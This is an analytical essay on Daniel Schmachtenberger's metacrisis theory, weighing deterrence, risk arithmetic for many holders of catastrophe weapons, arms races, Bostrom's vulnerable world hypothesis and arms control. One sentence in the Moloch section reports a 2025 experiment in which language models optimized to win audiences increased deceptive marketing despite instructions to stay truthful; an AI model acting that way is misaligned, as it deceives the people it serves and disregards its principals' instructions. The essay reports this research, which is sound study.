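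Governments use police and prisons, not mutually assured destruction, to deter millions of their citizens from killing each other with guns and cars. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019) argues that this deterrence fails when anyone can attack anyone else from anywhere, because the state can no longer act as referee. Deterrence also has less room for error with a true catastrophe weapon, because one failure could be the last, while criminal law can fail thousands of times a year and still do its job.

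### The arithmetic of many holders

Even if each party that holds a catastrophe weapon is very unlikely to use it, the risk that one of them will can be large when there are many such parties. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives a formula for this risk. If E parties hold the weapon and each has a chance P of using it in a given year, the chance that civilization survives y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y. Civilization then has a 50 per cent chance of ending within about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

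The table sets P at one in a million. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) supplies the middle two groups: the 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars, and the roughly 180,000 people who wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

| Holders | Chance of use in a year | Chance of use in a century | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | About 690 years |
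| 2,755 | 0.3% | 24% | 251 years |
| 180,000 | 16% | Almost 100% | Under 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | About 8 months |

Nobody has measured P, and the model makes three big assumptions. The first is that the holders act independently. If a shared cause, such as a war or a popular ideology, drives many of them, their attempts will cluster in bad years and leave more years with none. In the extreme case, where all million holders act together or not at all, the risk falls back to one in a million a year.

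The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in a hundred did, a million holders would pose a risk of about 1 per cent a year, which is far lower but still comes to 63 per cent over a century.

Finally, the model assumes the risk stays constant. Sotos defends this by arguing that new kinds of attack could keep appearing as fast as people learn to stop the old ones. That is possible, but a defence against a whole class of attacks would reduce E for all of them at once. The risk also depends on how likely each holder is to use its weapons, not just on the number of holders. Two superpowers that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war every year would be twice as dangerous as the thousand holders in the first row.

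Schmachtenberger reasons similarly when talking with Fridman, asking how likely it is that an attack won't happen this year, or in the next two, three or four years. But a risk that stays above zero need not end in catastrophe if it falls fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The total over all time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds 2 per cent. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a decade, catastrophe eventually becomes certain, with a median wait of about 690 years.

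The risk therefore has to fall fast enough. If it fell only to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its initial value in successive decades, catastrophe would still be certain in theory, but the median wait would be more than 10³⁰ years. Schmachtenberger is right to ask whether society can "bind" the danger almost completely over the long term, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show that it can't.

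### Who would want to use one?

Fridman suspects that P is tiny among people able to build terrible weapons. He suggests that competence and the wish to destroy are inversely correlated, so these people rarely want to use such weapons. He says that he and many others could easily think of ways to hurt a lot of people, yet there is surprisingly little mass murder.

Building something catastrophic still takes years of study, and Schmachtenberger accepts that people who put in those years are "a little bit" less likely to want to damage civilization. But he points to Genghis Khan and Napoleon, who were very competent and quite willing to destroy. His main reply is that in a large population, even rare exceptions are enough to cause a catastrophe, and that attackers can buy technology they couldn't build.

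Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on that last point. Suppose one person in ten million wants to end civilization, which is 800 people worldwide, and one in 10,000 can build the weapon. If the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. Fridman's correlation would lower it further. If someone then sells a version that one person in ten can use, the expected number rises to 80, and the personality of skilled builders no longer offers much protection.

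*Kevin Esvelt on cults that want to kill everyone* distinguishes people who want everyone dead from those who only want to bring down civilization. Esvelt thinks the motives aren't hard to imagine: someone might believe that nature would be better off without humans, that most lives contain too much suffering, or that people were happier as hunter-gatherers. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, held something like the last view. He had been a mathematics professor at Berkeley, and his letter bombs were sophisticated enough to baffle the FBI for over a decade, which shows that skill and destructive intent can occur together.

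Kaczynski killed only three people in 17 years, and Aum Shinrikyo and the groups that Kallenborn studied also fell far short of their ambitions. These cases show that the intent exists, but they are too few to show how common it is. Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World* quotes van Nedervelde, who fears a clever individual with a grudge more than an organization like al-Qaeda. A loner may be harder to detect because he has no accomplices to betray him, but he also has nobody to help in the laboratory.

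Fridman's objection has another weakness, which Sotos notices in his own model. He assigns every holder the same small probability, P, of using the weapon, as if people came to hold it by accident. Most biologists do acquire their skills for ordinary reasons, but someone who acquires the weapon in order to use it has a P close to 1, and one such person adds more to the risk than 100,000 harmless biologists.

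## Rivalry, Moloch and the metacrisis: why he thinks civilization must change

The weakness of deterrence would matter much less if people stopped inventing catastrophe weapons. Schmachtenberger thinks they can't stop while they are rivals. This is the third premise of his argument and his main reason for wanting a different kind of civilization.

### How an arms race traps both sides

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a new weapon. In this table, higher scores are better and A's score comes first.

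| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A scores 0 by holding back and 1 by building. So A does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it's worse than mutually assured destruction, where a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

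A multipolar trap is the same problem with any number of parties. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger gives two examples in which people cause damage that none of them wants. Loggers clear a forest because their competitors would otherwise take the wood, and businesses pollute a river because proper disposal would cut their profits.

Many people call these traps Moloch, after a god in the Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children. The usage comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* explains. Alexander finds the name useful because treating the system as a person makes it obvious that nobody is in charge of it. In his account, someone in a competition finds a way to win by sacrificing something else they value, and the others have to copy them or lose. They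 all end up in the same relative position as before, but without the thing they sacrificed.

Language Log also cites a 2025 experiment by Batu El and James Zou, who optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

Nintil's *slaying alexanders moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that the result would be much happier if they were 95 per cent selfish. In the table above, A would still build at 95 per cent. A gains one point by building and B loses three, so A would hold back only if it cared about B more than a third as much as about itself.

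### Rivalry multiplied by technology

Schmachtenberger adds that no advantage lasts. As soon as one side uses a new weapon, he tells Rutt, its rivals see it, figure out how it works and make improved versions. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position, but with more powerful weapons, and the race continues.

He contrasts this with lions and gazelles. Lions get faster through genetic change, which is slow enough for gazelles to get faster too, and even the best lion is perhaps twice as formidable as an average one. A president can command billions of times more killing power than an ordinary citizen. Schmachtenberger thinks competition for power always does some harm, and that the harm grows with the power while the planet stays the same size, so he says that rivalry combined with exponential technology "self-terminates". Since he thinks nobody can stop the technology, he concludes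 in Sustainable Human's *How Not to Go Extinct* that "we either figure out anti-rivalry or we go extinct".

One problem with this reasoning is that more dangerous weapons also change the incentives. Suppose the score when both countries build falls from 1 to −5. If B builds, A now does better by holding back and scoring 0. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, in which one side has a reason to give way. Greater danger can therefore weaken the incentive to build, but only if governments believe the danger is real. A leader who thinks the disaster is unlikely, or that it will happen under someone else, will still score the outcome where both build as 1.

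### Why he thinks solving one risk at a time isn't enough

Schmachtenberger believes that a few underlying causes, his "generator functions", lie behind all the catastrophic risks that humans have created. The risks and their shared causes together make up what he calls the metacrisis. The notes to Your Undivided Attention list three generator functions:

- rivalrous dynamics
- the destruction of what people depend on, from the living world to their own ability to pay attention
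- exponential technology

The second of these causes rests on a distinction between complex things, such as forests, which can grow back after a fire, and complicated things, such as houses, which can't repair themselves. Schmachtenberger thinks an economy that keeps turning forests into houses becomes more fragile. The three causes also work together when it comes to weapons. Rivalry gives people a reason to build them, technology makes them cheaper, and fragile infrastructure lets a small attack do more damage.

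His list varies between sources, though. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* has only two items, because it combines rivalry and technology into one. When he talks to Rutt, he includes the fact that breaking things is easier than building them, and people's habit of solving narrow problems in ways that create bigger ones. The internal combustion engine, for instance, rid cities of horse manure but warmed the climate. He tells Rutt that one could prove the generator functions account for every catastrophic risk, but that the proof would take longer than they have.

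Such a proof would have to cover disasters caused by bad luck. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes a 1954 American bomb test that scientists expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't react. A perfectly cooperative world could make a similar mistake with a more dangerous experiment, so it would also need to be careful.

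Schmachtenberger argues that if the causes stay in place, solving one problem only gives a respite until another appears. According to Civilization Emerging's outline of his ideas, radical investment might slow individual risks but can't prevent them all. If ten independent risks each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6 per cent, and eliminating one risk would only reduce it to 8.6 per cent.

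But the risks may be very unequal. If one has a 5 per cent chance of happening and the other nine have 0.5 per cent each, the chance of at least one happening is 9.2 per cent, and eliminating the largest risk lowers that to 4.4 per cent. Some effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways to do good, work on AI for roughly this reason, as they expect its dangers to arrive before the others. Buying time is also worth more than Schmachtenberger suggests if people use it to develop defences.

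### Weapons and side effects

His theory covers both intended harm and harm that is a side effect. A trawler crew damages the ocean to catch fish and would leave it intact if that paid as well, so a tax or a quota can change the crew's behaviour. Neither has any effect on someone who releases a pandemic virus in order to kill people.

Bostrom separates these cases more carefully. He attributes arms races and climate change to incentives that would tempt ordinary people or governments. Cheap weapons, by contrast, are dangerous because they could become available to the few people he calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

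Schmachtenberger's argument has a gap. Rivalry explains why states and companies keep developing dangerous technology, but not why a lone nihilist would use it. Ending rivalry might slow the development of new weapons and make some people less angry, but people would still know how to make the existing ones, and some might still want to use them.

### Catastrophe or control

Schmachtenberger thinks civilization is heading for one of two bad outcomes. He calls them attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to move towards. Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor* describes them as chaotic breakdown and oppressive authoritarian control, which develops in response to the danger of breakdown. In the Your Undivided Attention notes, his example of chaos is the West's failure to regulate its markets, and his example of oppression is China's digital authoritarianism.

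Cheap weapons push societies towards control because they weaken ordinary law enforcement. As he explains to Rutt, a law only works if the state can use force against people who break it. This is why the United Nations can't make a nuclear state disarm. If an individual had a pandemic weapon that would go off automatically when the police came for them, the state couldn't enforce its laws against that person either. The obvious remedy is to watch everybody closely enough that nobody can get such a weapon.

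He predicts that a surveillance state would fail too, because central control stifles innovation and the state would fall behind its rivals. China's success with batteries, drones and AI makes that look doubtful. A worldwide surveillance state would have no rivals to fall behind, though it might still adapt badly to new problems.

Schmachtenberger's friend and mentee Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, applies the same two outcomes to AI. In a 2025 TED talk, Harris argued that giving powerful AI to everyone leads to chaos, while restricting it to a few companies and governments leads to dystopia. He called for a "narrow path" between them, on which power comes with matching responsibility. His proposal is easier to act on than a demand to end rivalry, because a government can make a company legally responsible for what its model does. The proposal works less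 well for a model that anyone can download and run anonymously.

### Bostrom's easy nukes

Bostrom reaches a similar choice through a thought experiment in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. If governments confiscated glass and batteries, some people would hide them. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity.

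His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have many different motives, including destructive ones. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

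Weapons can threaten civilization without being extremely easy to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a virus that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

He argues that only two changes would protect against most such technologies. One is extremely effective preventive policing. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The other is global governance strong enough to stop states from using such weapons themselves and to make every state police its own population, since a pandemic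 could start in any country that didn't.

Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could entrench a tyranny or let one bad ideology capture the whole world. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, but he warns against waiting for proof of the threat, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.

Schmachtenberger puts more hope in changing people's incentives and values, but Bostrom's reasoning weakens the case for that approach. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization might reduce the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how powerful the weapons will be. If one attacker is enough, reducing the number of potential attackers from a thousand to five hundred achieves very little.

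*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear, and describes a range of positions in between. Nielsen points out that the danger depends partly on circumstances people can change. For example, a virus that would devastate a population with no immunity might do little to one that already has it. He wants to keep liberal institutions, including markets, but redesign them so that developing protective technology is more profitable than developing dangerous technology, which would change what people compete over without requiring them to stop competing.

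### The third attractor

Schmachtenberger's own answer is a "third attractor", a stable future that avoids both catastrophe and oppression. According to the Your Undivided Attention notes, it must consist of the people themselves, "comprehensively educated and enabled by humane technology". Green Pill's *The Metacrisis with Daniel Schmachtenberger* describes a world that uses exponential technology and is more antifragile, meaning that it gets stronger under stress. Both descriptions are appealing, but they give a government little to act on.

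He is more concrete with Rutt. He wants an "anti-rivalrous" society, in which one person's gain also benefits everyone else. People would share many things they now own, such as cars, and a shared fleet might need only a twentieth of today's number. Open accounting would make it hard to profit secretly at other people's expense. Small communities would notice and look after anyone who was becoming dangerous. He knows of no way to achieve this while private property exists.

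He admits that the communities would be doing a kind of surveillance, though neighbours would do it out of care, instead of the state. People who have lived in small villages may find this less reassuring than he does.

Schmachtenberger imagines the transition starting with a small group of early adopters who build a new society in which nobody has a reason to lie. Its members would cooperate so well that they would out-innovate everyone else, then share both their inventions and their way of organizing. He argues that rivals couldn't turn this way of organizing into a weapon, because adopting it would remove their reason to fight. But a country whose people are honest with each other could still be ruthless toward other countries. Armies already depend on trust among their own soldiers, and Schmachtenberger himself says that earlier advances in coordination helped groups defeat outsiders.

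He presents the transition as a thought experiment and concedes that nobody has adequately specified the new system. Effective altruists who have looked at metacrisis theory also find it vague and hard to test, and some prefer specific reforms with measurable results, such as better voting systems. Others object to the word "crisis" because coordination problems have existed throughout history. The theory's defenders reply that it draws attention to the danger of authoritarian control, which people can easily overlook when trying to prevent a catastrophe.

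### Would repaired democracy be enough?

Rutt suggests a less radical solution, without fully endorsing it. Governments could limit the influence of money on politics and charge people for the damage they do to others. He proposes a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises by $10 a year to $200. If China refused to tax carbon, other countries could put an equivalent tariff on Chinese goods.

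Schmachtenberger calls the general approach formally impossible. He argues that a country that taxes carbon puts itself at a disadvantage, and that China could sell to countries such as Brazil and Russia that didn't impose the tariff. Voters would see their economy falling behind and demand repeal, and companies harmed by the law would spend more on fighting it than anyone would spend defending it.

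The obstacles he describes are real, but they don't make the approach impossible. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined, including both Cold War superpowers. Carbon is harder to tackle this way because fossil fuels are much harder to replace than those chemicals were. In January 2026, the European Union began applying a carbon charge to some imports, which is close to what Rutt described.

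A more serious limitation of Rutt's remedy for this topic is that it deals with side effects, such as carbon emissions, which a government can tax. A tax can't deter someone who intends to use a virus for mass murder.

### Rivals who limited themselves

Rutt also mentions the political economist Elinor Ostrom, but Schmachtenberger doesn't discuss her in his long reply. Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule let each citizen send only as many cows to the common pasture as they could feed over the winter. The farmers still owned their cows and competed with each other. They avoided the trap because they could see each other's herds and fine anyone who cheated.

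These communities were small, and their mistakes could do only local damage, such as ruining a meadow. Arms control is a better test for weapons, and we can use the scores in the table at the start of this section to work out when it can succeed. Suppose the game repeats every year and each country holds back until it catches the other building weapons, after which it builds forever. Let d be how much a country values next year's score compared with this year's, and let k be the number of years before its rival notices any cheating. Holding back forever is worth 3 / (1 − d), and cheating is worth (4 − 3dᵏ) / (1 − d), so holding back is at least as good if dᵏ is at least ⅓. If the rival notices within a year, d only has to be 0.33. If it takes ten years, d has to be about 0.9, and if the rival never notices, cheating is always worth more.

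The historical record fits this fairly well. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated almost 2,700 missiles, and inspectors from each side could visit the other's bases. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret programme. Schmachtenberger is right that nobody can force a nuclear state to disarm, but the missile treaty didn't depend on force, since each side could start building again if it caught the other cheating.

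In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit. The world's arsenals have also shrunk, from 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Bostrom still regards nuclear disarmament as a failure, because decades of effort haven't removed the threat. Much of the reduction came after the Cold War ended, when the United States and Russia had less to fight about.

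Cheap weapons would be much harder to control in this way. Inspectors can't look inside every laboratory as easily as they can count missile silos, and a small group that wants to attack once doesn't care how it fares afterward. Treaties can still stop states from developing weapons that small groups might later copy.

### Does rivalry have to end?

Schmachtenberger's disagreement with Rutt depends partly on what counts as rivalry. He tells Rutt that separate nation states and private wealth are themselves the basis of rivalry, so ending it would require changing much more than harmful competition. If rivalry meant only getting ahead at other people's expense, limits that removed the harm would also end the rivalry, and the two would hardly disagree.

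His argument shows only that the harm from competition can't keep growing forever on a finite planet, which doesn't justify going that far. If people's power to do damage doubled every decade, the total harm would stay level as long as the share of that power they used destructively halved every decade. That would be very hard to achieve, because the limits would have to keep getting tighter and a single failure with the worst weapons could be fatal. But people could do it through inspections, better defences or restrictions on the most dangerous research, while still competing over nearly everything else.

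In discussing how countries might avoid a nuclear first strike, Bostrom gives Finland and Sweden as an example of neighbours that don't fear each other. They are separate states with private property, and they compete for exports and investment. Their friendship wouldn't stop one person from releasing a pandemic virus, but abolishing the border and private property wouldn't reliably prevent that either.
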